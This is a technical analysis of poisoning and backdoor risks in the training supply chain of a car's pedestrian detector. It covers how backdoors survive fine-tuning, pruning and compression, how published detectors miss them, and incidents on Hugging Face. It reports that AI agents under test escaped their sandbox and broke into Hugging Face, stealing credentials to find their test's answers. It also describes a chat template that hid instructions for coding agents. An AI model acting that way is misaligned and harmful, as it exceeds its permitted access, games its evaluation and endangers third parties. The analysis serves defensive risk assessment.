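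In a pipeline like Qualcomm's, a false map edit could change which recordings the engineers choose. If someone deleted the pedestrian crossings in a district, a search for crossings would miss the footage from there. The attacker could not alter an image or a label this way, so the likely result is a detector trained on too few examples of some kinds of street, not one with a backdoor. Comparing the map with the recordings should reveal the missing crossings. These three works concern damage to the map, and none measures the effect on a driving model.

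### Labelling firms

Labellers already have access to the data, because their job is to write the labels. In Australia, Cyber Security CRC's *Poison the well* (2023) lists human labelling as a separate cyber threat from data poisoning. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) tells organisations to identify which AI vendors can access their data and how those vendors use it.

The usual checks are to review a sample of images a second time, compare the labels automatically with a model's output, and test the dataset against written requirements. Such requirements catch missing annotations more easily than deliberately wrong ones. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a requirement for at least 10,000 images, all annotated. A set of 11,000 with 1,500 unannotated images fails. A set in which a labeller marked three pedestrians in an image and deliberately left out the fourth would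 probably pass, because the test counts images.

To save money, companies let a model propose labels and have people correct them, and Abbaspour and colleagues cite reductions in manual work of up to 33% to 36%. The model's publisher therefore influences every label that nobody corrects. An automatic check that uses the same model or a closely related one will tend to repeat the model's mistakes.

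Han and colleagues assumed a dishonest vendor in their lane-detection attack and measured the damage once the corrupted images were in the training set. Their results do not show how often a customer's reviewers would have rejected the images at delivery.

### Customer vehicles

Carmakers also collect data from cars already on the road. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a loop in which software flags frames that the current model got wrong, people or models relabel them, and the company retrains the model and sends it back to the cars. By their account, Tesla had collected more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026.

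Any passer-by can influence what those cameras record, and because the loop selects scenes that confuse the model, someone who stages a confusing scene on a busy road has a fair chance of getting it into the training set. But correct labels would work against the attacker. If a labeller correctly boxes every person with the patterned bag, the detector gets better at seeing such people. The attacker therefore also needs wrong labels, either from an accomplice or from an automatic labelling model that the pattern already fools. That model's mistakes would then be used to train the next model.

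Forging the uploads would give an attacker more control, but it requires breaking into vehicles or the carmaker's servers, which authentication and ordinary network security are meant to prevent. Carlini and colleagues and Graf and colleagues took their measurements on websites, so their prices and probabilities can't be applied to fleets.

### Bought and synthetic data

A company that buys recordings depends on the seller and on everyone who supplied the seller. *AI Data Security* recommends that buyers ask for a formal certificate that the data are free from known compromised material. Because the certificate covers only known compromises, a seller who never checked for poisoned data could sign it in good faith.

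Simulators such as CARLA, an open-source program for virtual driving, produce each image together with its correct label. No labelling firm is needed, but anyone who can alter the simulator or its library of objects controls both the images and the labels. Developers have also begun to create rare scenes with generative world models. These models learn from large collections of video, so it also matters who could alter that video. The *BadDreamer* experiment measured a backdoored world model's own predictions and planned paths, but not the effect on a second model trained on scenes it generated.

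Abbaspour and colleagues propose adding synthetic scenes to the test set as well as the training set, as evidence that the system copes with hazards such as deep shadows. If one generator supplies both sets and never produces a certain kind of pedestrian, the detector will not learn to detect such pedestrians, and the test will not reveal the failure.

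## What can be hidden in a pretrained model, and does fine-tuning remove it?

The supplier builds the pedestrian detector on a downloaded backbone, which can hide malicious code in its file or a backdoor in its weights or architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections). Fine-tuning on clean data erases some weight backdoors and weakens others, but researchers have built backdoors that stay dormant until the user adapts the model. Most of the removal methods they tested either damaged the model or lowered the attack success rate only until further training.

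### Code, weights and architecture

Malicious code in a model file attacks the computer that opens it. Some file formats hold instructions as well as numbers. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes how an attacker can use the export functions of TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework, to embed shell commands in a saved model. The commands run when someone loads the file, and the model's predictions stay the same. An inspector can look for them by comparing the operations in the file with an approved list, and can load the file on an isolated machine first. These checks look only for malicious code, so a file that passes may still contain a network that fails to detect pedestrians.

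A backdoor in the weights changes only their values. The backdoored network has the same layers and the same number of weights as a clean copy, and an inspector who opens the file sees millions of ordinary-looking numbers. Finding the backdoor therefore requires analysing how the model behaves.

An architectural backdoor is an extra branch in the network's graph, the sequence of operations that turns an image into an output. In principle, anyone with a reference design can find the branch by comparing the network's graph with the reference, but Childress and her co-authors cite a user study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an injected branch. A compromised compiler or export tool can also add the branch after developers have reviewed their source code, so the comparison has to use the exported file.

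| Hidden in | What it can do | What inspection can show | After retraining all weights from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file | Run commands on the computer that loads it | Operations that a model shouldn't need | Too late, because the commands run on loading |
| The weights | Change the output when the trigger appears | Ordinary-looking numbers | Gone, if the new data are clean |
| The architecture | Change the output when the trigger appears | An extra branch, given a reference design | Still there |

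### Why fine-tuning may leave a backdoor in place

Fine-tuning corrects a weight only as far as that weight contributes to errors on the new data. Take a weight w that multiplies a feature a. One step of ordinary training on one image changes it to

new w = w − η · a · g,

where η is the step size and g is how strongly the loss depends on the result that w feeds into. If a responds only to the trigger, it is zero on every clean street image, and w keeps its value. Real networks are less tidy. Features respond weakly to many things and the layers before them change too, so a backdoor can erode even though no training image contains the trigger.

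In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned backdoored classifiers for German traffic signs on a much smaller set of clean Belgian signs. A backdoor planted through poisoned data, as in BadNets, faded slowly. Another, made by editing individual weights by hand, disappeared after a single pass through the data.

How much of the backbone the user retrains also matters. *BadEncoder* (2021) introduced an attack on image encoders, which users often leave unchanged and combine with a small classifier of their own. The backdoored encoder computes similar features for triggered images and for images of the attacker's chosen class, so a classifier trained on those features confuses the two. The attack worked on encoders published by Google and OpenAI. Latent Backdoor, an attack from 2019, relied on the user freezing some of the layers.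 *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack's success rate dropped from 99% to 0% when the user fine-tuned all of them. A supplier who retrained the whole network therefore had good reason to feel safe from attacks of that kind.

### BadBone, a backdoor that waits for the user

*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) attacks visual prompt learning, in which the user freezes the backbone's weights and trains only a border of pixels, called the prompt, that goes around every input image. A fixed table translates the backbone's original classes into the user's, so an output that once meant one kind of fish might now mean "airplane".

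The attacker prepares the backbone by alternating between two steps. They first learn a prompt on stand-in data, imitating what the user will do later. Then they hold that prompt fixed and retrain the backbone on images that contain the trigger and carry the attacker's label, clean images from the same task, and images from the original pretraining set. Two rounds took about 11.5 hours on one GPU. The attacker then publishes the backbone and plays no part in what the user does with it.

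The researchers tested three backbones (ResNet18, ResNet50 and BiT-M-RN50) on small photographs, house numbers and satellite images. The trigger was a white square 10 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide. With a backdoored ResNet50, it produced the attacker's answer on 98.66%, 99.19% and 96.92% of images in the three tasks. A clean backbone with its own prompt gave that answer on 10.68% to 22.96% of the same images. Without a prompt, the trigger had no effect, with a success rate of 0.10% on both the backdoored and the clean model.

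The backdoored ResNet50 classified 72.03% of the images in its original task correctly, compared with 76.15% for the clean version, so a user who checked its accuracy against the published figure might have noticed the drop. On the small photographs, however, its accuracy with a prompt was 91.04%, compared with 51.58% for the clean version, because the attacker had already trained it on that task. A user comparing candidate backbones would probably have picked the backdoored one.

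The attacker has to guess what the backbone will be used for, but the guess can be rough. With stand-in photographs from a different collection with similar classes, the attack still succeeded 97.64% of the time on ResNet18. With stand-in portraits labelled by gender, it succeeded 79.26% of the time, but the model classified only 11.50% of clean photographs correctly in a ten-class task, which no user would accept. The attack also assumes that the user adopts the provider's recommended class table.

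Yang and colleagues then ran six published defences on models that were adapted to the small photographs or meant for them. They ran the three detectors on six models, a targeted and an untargeted version of each backbone. The untargeted version is meant to produce any wrong answer.

| Defence | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Detection | Rated all six models clean |
| ABS | Detection | Rated all six models clean |
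| MNTD | Detection | 98% and 100% of its 50 classifiers flagged the two BiT-M-RN50 models, but only 2% to 40% flagged the four ResNets |
| NAD | Removal | Attack success on ResNet50 stayed at 99.10%, and accuracy fell from 91.04% to 81.72% |
| CLP | Removal | Removed the backdoor from ResNet18, and accuracy fell from 77.52% to 52.10% |
| D-BR | Removal | Left the backdoor in ResNet18, and accuracy fell to 13.94% |

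Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* seems too harsh in describing the model after CLP as too degraded to rely on, as do the researchers in counting CLP as a failure. A clean ResNet18 with its own prompt reaches only 54.10% on this task, so CLP left the user about two percentage points worse off than with a clean backbone. The user mostly lost the benefit of the attacker's extra training.

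Dormancy, the usual explanation, also does not fully account for the detectors' failure. Help Net Security attributes the clean results to dormancy because the backbone does not misbehave until a user adapts it. That would defeat a scan at download, but Yang and colleagues describe running the three detectors on models that already had a prompt, so some other weakness must explain why those scans missed the backdoor.

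The supplier of the pedestrian detector would fine-tune the backbone, which the experiments don't cover directly. The nearest evidence is the NAD test, which began by fine-tuning the backdoored model on 50,000 clean images from its original task. There is no record of the attack in a deployed system.

### When fine-tuning or compression activates the backdoor

Jin and colleagues studied ordinary fine-tuning, in which every weight may change. Their attacker fine-tunes several copies of the backbone on stand-in data and looks for a trigger that works on those copies but not on the original. The attacker then trains the backbone on the trigger and the user's expected task together, and finally trains it to ignore the trigger, so that the backdoor stays dormant until a user fine-tunes the published backbone. Fine-tuning such a ResNet50 on clean satellite images raised the trigger's success rate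 from 0.01% to 87.05%. Accuracy on clean images was 92.87%.

Their explanation is almost the reverse of the one for unused weights. Because the backbone learns the task and the backdoor together, both come to depend on the same features. Fine-tuning preserves features that help with the task, so the backdoor persists too. In support, they found that backbones that had learned the clean task better before release also had higher attack success after fine-tuning, with a moderate correlation of 0.54. Learning the task was not enough by itself, since an older attack that also trained the backbone on the task had a success rate below 20%.

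This attacker also has to anticipate the task. When the user's satellite images came from a different collection that shared the target class, "parking lot", the trigger caused a fine-tuned ResNet50 to classify 87% of images from other classes as parking lots. The rates were 49% and 40% on two newer kinds of backbone. When the attacker prepared for house numbers and the user fine-tuned on handwritten digits, the rate was 0.04%. But the purpose of a backbone for street scenes is easy to guess. The trigger is less suited to the road, because it is a pattern added digitally across the whole image, which a passer-by with a printed bag could hardly reproduce. In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly simulated the user's fine-tuning, and report that the backdoor activated on a range of datasets and fine-tuning methods.

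Compression can also activate a backdoor. Before a network goes into a vehicle, engineers often quantise it, storing each weight in fewer bits, typically 8 instead of 32, so that it runs faster on a small chip. This rounding shifts the weights slightly, and an attacker can choose the original weights so that the shifts activate the backdoor. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeats an earlier experiment of this kind on small image classifiers. At full precision, the backdoor was dormant and the model was about 83% accurate, like the control. At 8 bits, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time. The paper also covers low-rank compression, which replaces large tables of weights with products of smaller ones.

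A supplier may approve a model before compression and then ship the compressed version. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) treats this as a gap in integrity between the certified model and the deployed one, and finds that quantisation-aware training and checks across several compression schemes do not close it. Scanning only the compressed file is also insufficient, since *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) reports that quantisation can make backdoor detectors less effective. The supplier therefore has to examine the model both before and after compression.

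### Backdoors that survive retraining

The architectural backdoor that Bober-Irizar and colleagues built needs no learned weights. They added a connection from the input image to a layer near the end of the network, with a few fixed operations on it that respond to a tiny checkerboard. Let p be a pixel's brightness, from −1 for black to 1 for white. For every block of 3 × 3 pixels the branch computes

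score = average of (e^(βp) − δ)^α × average of (e^(−βp) − δ)^α.

The first average is large only if the block contains white pixels, and the second only if it contains black ones. With β = 1, δ = 1 and α = 10, the values the researchers used in a simpler version, a checkerboard scores about 12,000 and a plain white block about 2. The branch adds the score to the layer's output. On ordinary images it adds almost nothing, so training proceeds normally, with little pressure to counteract the branch.

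A checkerboard in the corner of the image reduced the accuracy of a classifier for small photographs from 80.2% to 10.0%, which is chance level for ten classes. This architectural backdoor survived fine-tuning from German to Belgian signs. When the researchers reset all the weights and trained the network on a face dataset, the backdoors made with poisoned data or edited weights disappeared, but the checkerboard still reduced accuracy to chance. Childress and colleagues cite a larger test in which another architectural backdoor kept a 96.2% success rate after complete retraining on clean data, while the success rate of a BadNets backdoor fell below 2%.

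An attacker who doesn't know the final weights can't use a branch like this one to choose which wrong answer the network gives. In a pedestrian detector, the branch would disrupt the output but not reliably produce "no pedestrian". It is also one of the easier backdoors to remove once found. According to Childress and colleagues, cutting out the checkerboard branch reduced attack success from 100% to 2% without loss of accuracy. Designs that spread the logic over several layers are much harder to cut out, because no single part looks malicious and some parts also serve normal computation. A supplier can avoid most of the problem by taking the network's definition from a trusted library and loading only the weights from the publisher, but would still need to check the compiler and export tool.

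### Why an apparent removal may not last

Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, on the theory that the backdoor uses them. Jin and colleagues tested pruning on their satellite-image classifier at different stages.

| Treatment | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 92.87% | 87.05% |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 92.22% | 60.46% |
| Fine-tuning, then pruning | 61.69% | 20.13% |
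| Fine-tuning, pruning, then more fine-tuning | 92.38% | 47.63% |

In the third row, the defence seems to have worked, but the model lost about a third of its accuracy. No one would ship that model, so a developer would fine-tune it again. The last row shows the result of doing this with only clean images.

The attack also returned after distillation, which trains a suspect model to imitate a reference model. A distillation method called MIMIC reduced attack success to below 4% in every case, but later fine-tuning on clean data raised it to between 7% and 47%. Distillation worked best with a truly clean reference model, but a supplier who has a clean backbone of the same kind could use that instead of the suspect model. Of the seven defences in the study, only CLIP-Inspector dealt with the attack convincingly. It flagged all five backdoored models based on CLIP, a network that matches images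 with text, and reduced attack success to 2.15% with 95.07% accuracy, but it works only on CLIP-based models.

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) investigated why backdoors come back. They took models that several removal methods had apparently cleaned and trained them for five more passes on 1,000 images, a few of them poisoned. Backdoor attacks on models cleaned by the leading pruning and fine-tuning methods then succeeded, on average, roughly 82% and 85% of the time. The same training did not create a backdoor in models that had never had one, so the cleaned models must have kept something of the original backdoor.

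The researchers traced this to how little the weights had moved. The usual cleaning methods stop the trigger from working but leave the weights so close to the backdoored ones that a little training in the wrong direction can restore the backdoor. When the researchers fine-tuned on images with the real trigger and correct labels, the weights moved further away and the backdoor did not return. Defenders rarely know the trigger, so the researchers also developed a method that reconstructs an approximate one and uses it to push the weights further from the backdoored model. This method kept attack success low in their retuning tests.

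Retuning requires access to the weights, which an attacker will seldom have once the detector is in a car. But the supplier may retrain the model for every software release, and this could also restore the backdoor if the new fleet data contain even a few images with the old trigger. Min and colleagues also reactivated the backdoor in cleaned models by making small changes to the input, without altering any weights. All these removal experiments used image classifiers, so the percentages may differ for a pedestrian detector.

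Retraining from scratch is the most dependable way to remove a backdoor in the weights, because it discards the weights. But the supplier also loses the pretraining, which was the reason to download the backbone, and would need a large collection of images to replace it. A few hundred poisoned images in that collection might be enough to plant a new backdoor.

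## How likely is poisoning in industrial safety-critical systems?

No one has a reliable figure for how often attackers poison industrial models. In the publicly documented attacks on AI supply chains, attackers ran malicious code on a victim's computer or tampered with the files around a model. None of these cases involves a learned backdoor in a deployed safety function, so ordinary criminals do not appear to choose this kind of attack. The record is much weaker evidence about patient insiders or states, because a well-made backdoor leaves little to report.

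### Malicious models on Hugging Face

Most of the recorded cases happened on Hugging Face, a platform where anyone can publish models and datasets. A scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories there on 26 November 2026 found five malicious language models with a total of 2,428 downloads (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, malspark website).

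All five used GGUF, a file format for running language models on one's own computer. A GGUF file contains the weights and usually a chat template, a short program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. An account called Mir2k attached a Windows trojan to the end of two such files, in a part that loading software never reads. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the account uploaded the models with harmless templates, then replaced them on 26 November with templates that made the models begin every answer with a command. Anyone who pasted that command into PowerShell, the Windows command line, would unpack and start the trojan.

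The other three models came from an account called timdedid. When a user's message contained "What is", the template added a hidden instruction to download and run a script. The instruction was aimed at coding agents, which are models with permission to run commands. Because this backdoor is in the template rather than the weights, replacing the template removes it.

The "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title are downloads, and Düzgün acknowledges that fewer people may have been affected. People who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November received the trojan without the command that starts it. The scan also doesn't give a rate for poisoning. Five repositories in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but Düzgün's tool checks templates and stray bytes without running the model, so it can't detect a backdoor in the weights.

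In May 2026, a fake copy of an OpenAI model reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that the publisher copied the description of Privacy Filter, which finds personal information in text, and told users to run a loading script. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, but HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. All but ten of the accounts that liked it had names that looked automatically generated. A supplier should therefore not treat a pretrained model's popularity as evidence that it is safe.

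In smaller cases, attackers often included no working model. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a supposed language model that was only a 10-kilobyte file of malicious code and was downloaded 108 times in three days. In November 2026, the security company JFrog found fake models that an AI agent had built to steal credentials. *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that the agent tested the first one on its own machine and published its own passwords. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog knew of no other victim.

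The platform's automatic checks missed some of these files. In 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found malicious models that had passed a scanner called Picklescan. It checks files against a list of dangerous functions, and it could not properly read files that were deliberately broken. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports that the model examined looked like a proof of concept.

Two other reports on Hugging Face add nothing to the evidence on poisoning. Stahie (2026), in *Hugging Face Repositories Used to Spread Android RAT*, describes criminals who used the platform only to store phone malware. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* covers model-loading library flaws that Hugging Face fixed in May 2026.

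### Attacks on the training process

The incident closest to the pedestrian detector involved Ultralytics, a widely used Python package for training and running object detectors. *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), by the Python package distributor PyPI, reports that the attacker compromised the project's automated build process and then the credential for publishing new versions. Four versions contained malicious code. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that these versions were available for more than 12 hours in December 2024.

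The code used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. If a supplier had installed one of these versions on its training machines, the same code could have changed labels or weights instead. People tend to notice mining because it uses a lot of computing power, but changing a few hundred labels would use too little to notice.

In 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern who had disrupted the training of one of its models. Yicai Global's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* reports that he used malicious code and that the company called rumours of losses in the tens of millions of dollars exaggerated. TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024) quotes the company as denying any effect on its online operations. The intern had the access that a poisoner would need, but the reports describe disruption,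 not a hidden trigger.

### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the solutions to their test. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they got in through a malicious dataset. When the platform's software processed the dataset, instructions hidden in it ran on Hugging Face's machines, and the agents used that access to collect credentials and reach other systems.

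Hugging Face said on 16 July that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and that its published software was clean. Its later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), says the agents accessed the contents of only five customer datasets, all apparently related to the test. OpenAI's technical report adds that the agents held users' credentials with write access, wrote to public dataset repositories and changed one private source-code repository, although nobody merged or released that change.

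The agents wrote to datasets on the platform, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had corrupted models or data that other people rely on. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such findings cover only what the investigators examined, and that the lack of an unauthorised release does not prove the agents were unable to make one. An intruder with the same access and a different aim might have altered a popular backbone.

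### Is there a public case of a learned backdoor?

The following table sorts the main incidents by what the attacker did.

| Incident | Kind of attack | Evidence of a learned backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Mir2k models, 2026 | Malware in the model file, started through the chat template | None |
| timdedid models, 2026 | Triggered instruction in the chat template | None, because the trigger was in the template |
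| Fake Privacy Filter, 2026 | Malicious loading script | None |
| Ultralytics, 2024 | Malicious code in a software package | None |
| ByteDance, 2024 | Insider disruption of training | None reported |
| Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 | Malicious dataset that ran code, then stolen credentials | None found |

These cases support the claim that documented attacks involve malicious code or tampered files and that no public case shows a learned backdoor in a deployed safety function. The ByteDance case comes closest to an exception, because the intern interfered with training itself.

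An unverified online post, *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset and it stayed up*, is a possible counterexample. Its writer claims to have published a backdoored dataset that people downloaded 2,400 times before the writer reported it in April 2026. The writer did not know whether anyone had trained a model on it or whether the backdoor had activated. Even if the story is true, it shows only that poisoned data stayed online for six months, not that it affected a product.

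### What the lack of reports can show

A learned backdoor becomes a publicly documented case only after someone presents the trigger, the system fails visibly, an investigator traces the failure to the weights, and someone publishes the finding. An investigator looking into why a car failed to detect a pedestrian will usually check more ordinary explanations first, such as glare or a dirty lens.

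Let d be the probability that a given backdoored product ends up as a public case, and N the number of such products. If the cases come to light independently, the probability of seeing no reports at all is

(1 − d)^N, or about e^(−Nd) when d is small.

If N products are backdoored and each has a chance d of becoming publicly known, the chance of seeing no reports falls below 5% once Nd reaches about 3. The absence of reports is therefore good evidence that there are no more than roughly 3/d backdoored products. There are probably fewer than 30 if one backdoor in ten would become public, or fewer than 3,000 if only one in a thousand would. These values of d are illustrative, and nobody knows the true one. If d is zero because no attacker has used a trigger yet, the absence of reports sets no limit.

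Malware has a much higher d than learned backdoors because analysts can recognise its code and trace its network traffic, as HiddenLayer did with the fake Privacy Filter. Malware would therefore dominate the public record even if the two were equally common. Learned backdoors are probably rarer, since they take more work and criminals have no obvious way to sell them, but the public record isn't enough to determine the ratio.

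The lack of reported cases is better evidence that poisoning has rarely caused harm than that it is rare. If attackers were regularly triggering backdoors in braking systems, unexplained failures would probably accumulate in one model of car, and the carmaker or a regulator would have reason to look for a common cause. An untriggered backdoor has caused no harm, but an attacker could still use it later.

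### What practitioners reported

Surveys of companies also help estimate the threat, although they mostly measure concern. For *Adversarial Machine Learning — Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström, Lambert and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations. Data poisoning worried them more than any other attack, and 25 of the 28 organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The researchers thought some of the worry about poisoning might be due to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users got it to post abuse.

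*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse et al., 2023) surveyed 139 practitioners and found that prior knowledge of machine-learning security affected how they perceived the threat. Low concern at a company may therefore reflect a lack of awareness.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse et al., 2024) compared the assumptions behind six well-studied kinds of attack with the practices of 271 practitioners. All six could apply in industry, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information that would seldom be available in practice. None of these surveys was limited to safety-critical products, and all predate the incidents in the table.

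### Why sceptics think poisoning is unlikely

An attacker who wants to damage a vehicle or a plant has easier methods than poisoning a model. In 2015, the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a moving Jeep Cherokee through its mobile connection, without needing access to training data, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In 2017, attackers installed malware called Triton, which involved no machine learning, in the safety controllers that are supposed to prevent explosions and toxic releases at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia.

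Poisoning also takes knowledge that outsiders rarely have. To corrupt our pedestrian detector, they would need to know or guess which backbone the supplier uses, which data pass the supplier's selection and review, and how it fine-tunes and compresses the network. They would also get little feedback. An attacker who breaks into a car's control unit can buy a car and test the attack on it, but one who poisons a dataset may wait two years for the finished vehicle and then find that the trigger does not work.

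Sceptics can add that honest mistakes do more harm than poisoning. In 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software kept changing its classification of her and was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The crash shows that an ordinary oversight can kill, although this one was in the design rather than the labelling. The labelling problems described in Saeeda and colleagues' interviews are also known to occur, whereas nobody has documented a poisoned label in a production car.

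This is persuasive as an argument about budgets. A supplier with poor labelling guidelines should fix those before it pays for a backdoor scanner. But it does not follow that the supplier can ignore poisoning, since an attacker can choose a situation that testers will miss.

### Why others disagree

The main reply to the sceptics is that one change far up the supply chain can reach every customer. In 2020, investigators discovered that attackers had inserted a backdoor into an update of SolarWinds' network-management software. The company estimated that up to 18,000 customers had installed the update. The attackers, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, then chose a much smaller number of organisations to break into. A poisoned backbone could similarly end up in several suppliers' detectors, including many detectors that the attacker does not know about.

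Some attackers also spend years preparing. A person using the name Jia Tan contributed to XZ Utils, a compression library found in most Linux systems, for more than two years before adding a backdoor in 2024. An engineer discovered it after noticing that remote logins had become about half a second slower. A backdoor in a neural network's weights adds no computation, so it would not cause such a delay.

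Sceptics can reasonably answer that the attackers in both cases used ordinary code, which suggests that even well-funded groups prefer code attacks when they work. That preference may change as companies get better at checking code. If a carmaker reviews every line of a supplier's software but accepts the supplier's weights file unexamined, the weights become a more attractive target.

The US government has restricted some vehicle suppliers because of what they could do. In January 2025, the Department of Commerce issued a rule on connected vehicles that bans the import or sale of passenger cars containing software for automated driving or for connecting to outside networks, if the software comes from a company with a sufficient link to China or Russia. The link can be ownership, control, or being subject to either country's jurisdiction. The software ban applies from model year 2027, and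 a separate ban on connectivity hardware starts with model year 2030.

The department was concerned that either government could use such a company to collect sensitive data or manipulate vehicles remotely. The rule therefore depends on who could pressure a supplier, and the department did not have to show that any supplier had planted anything. The rule is evidence of how one government judges the threat, but it doesn't establish how often suppliers act on foreign orders.

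The rule also leaves gaps in its coverage of learned components. It defines an automated driving system as one that can perform the entire driving task, so its provisions on these systems do not cover emergency braking in a car that a person drives. It exempts open-source software unless a company has modified it for its own use without sharing the changes. The exemption refers to human-readable source code, so it is unclear how it applies to a published weights file.

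### Who might do it, and why

An outsider who wants money has little reason to poison a pedestrian detector. The criminals on Hugging Face stole credentials and cryptocurrency, which they could use or sell at once. An outsider could try to extort a carmaker by threatening to reveal a trigger, but would first have to get the backdoor into the product. Buying expired domains, for example, gives an attacker cheap access to web data, but the backdoor would still have to get from that data into the product. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the fake Privacy Filter shared a server with malware associated with Silver Fox, a Chinese hacking group, but the connection is unproven, and the program in the repository was an ordinary password stealer.

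An employee of a labelling firm or model publisher has the access that an outsider lacks. The obvious motive is a grievance, but an outsider could also bribe her, which would be much cheaper than breaking in. She risks losing her job and being prosecuted, especially if the firm records who changed each label.

A supplier that corrupts its own product would more plausibly do so to pass a test than to cause a crash. Volkswagen did something similar with conventional software in its diesel cars, which detected official emissions tests and ran their pollution controls fully only then. It sold these cars for years before the US Environmental Protection Agency made the deception public in 2015. A supplier could likewise train a detector to recognise the carmaker's test track and perform better there. Because the track itself would trigger the good behaviour, testers would see that behaviour constantly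 and suspect nothing.

A state could recruit an employee, put legal pressure on a supplier or break into a model publisher. It also has the resources to prepare an attack that it may never use. A state is therefore the most plausible source of a backdoor meant to disable many vehicles or to harm a specific person. The table compares the four types, with costs and aims inferred from the cases above.

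| Attacker | Likely access | Main cost | Plausible aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Web data, public models, stolen credentials | Little money, but much guesswork about the pipeline | Theft or extortion |
| Insider at a vendor | Labels, training code or weights | Almost no money, but a risk of dismissal and prosecution | Revenge, or payment from someone else |
| Malicious supplier | The whole development of the component | Loss of contracts and legal liability if discovered | Passing acceptance tests with an inferior product |
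| State | Any of these, through recruitment, legal pressure or intrusion | Years of skilled work and a risk of retaliation | Sabotage kept in reserve, or an attack on a chosen target |

An attacker can also move from one row to another by obtaining someone else's credentials. Whoever compromised Ultralytics obtained the project's publishing credential, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face used its users' credentials. So even a supplier that trusts its vendors' employees has to consider who could log in as one of them.

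## How is a training pipeline analysed under ISO/SAE 21434?

In a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), vehicle security engineers list what an attacker could compromise, rate how bad the result would be and how easily an attacker could cause it, and then decide what to do. A TARA can cover the training of the pedestrian detector, but the ratings depend heavily on assumptions that nobody has tested. In the example below, changing one assumption raises the risk rating of a poisoned public dataset from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale.

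### The standard and UN Regulation 155

ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), contains requirements for managing security risk in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, from concept to decommissioning. It does not prescribe particular technologies. Its main product is a cybersecurity case, an evidence-backed argument that the remaining risks are not unreasonable. This is the security counterpart of a safety case.

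The standard is voluntary, but UN Regulation 155 gives carmakers a strong reason to use it. The UN's vehicle regulation forum, WP.29, adopted the regulation in June 2020. Countries that apply it include the EU states, the UK and Japan, but not the United States. In these countries, a carmaker needs a cybersecurity management system and a risk assessment of the vehicle type to get type approval, the official permission to sell a model. Most carmakers use ISO/SAE 21434 to meet these conditions.

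The regulation also requires carmakers to manage risks from suppliers. Its Annex 5 lists threats that the risk assessment must consider, such as staff who abuse their privileges on back-end servers, and software corrupted before a working update process delivers it. A poisoned weights file sent to cars as an update would fit the second description. The original list has no separate entry for training data. A WP.29 working group is now drafting a reference document on AI in vehicles that includes risks from data management. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Report of the 10th (July 2026) session* (2026), the group has until June 2027 to submit a formal document.

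### Does a pipeline that never ships fall within the scope?

Read literally, the scope of ISO/SAE 21434 excludes the training pipeline. The standard applies to systems in series-production vehicles, including their components and interfaces. Engineers can consider external systems such as back-end servers, but these are "not in the scope". The supplier's training computers and the labelling firm's web platform are even further from the vehicle, since a back-end server at least communicates with it.

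The trained weights, however, do ship as part of the emergency braking function, which the standard calls the item. An attack path is any set of deliberate actions that realises a threat to the item, and the definition does not limit where those actions take place. An analyst can therefore trace a path from the weights back to the labelling firm, even though the firm's platform is not an item. The definition of a weakness also includes flaws in a process or procedure, so a careless label review counts as a weakness.

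Several clauses reach the pipeline in this way:

- Clause 5, on the organisation, requires companies to manage tools that can influence an item's security. Training frameworks and labelling software fit that description.
- Clause 7 covers the division of security work between customer and supplier, which they record in a cybersecurity interface agreement.
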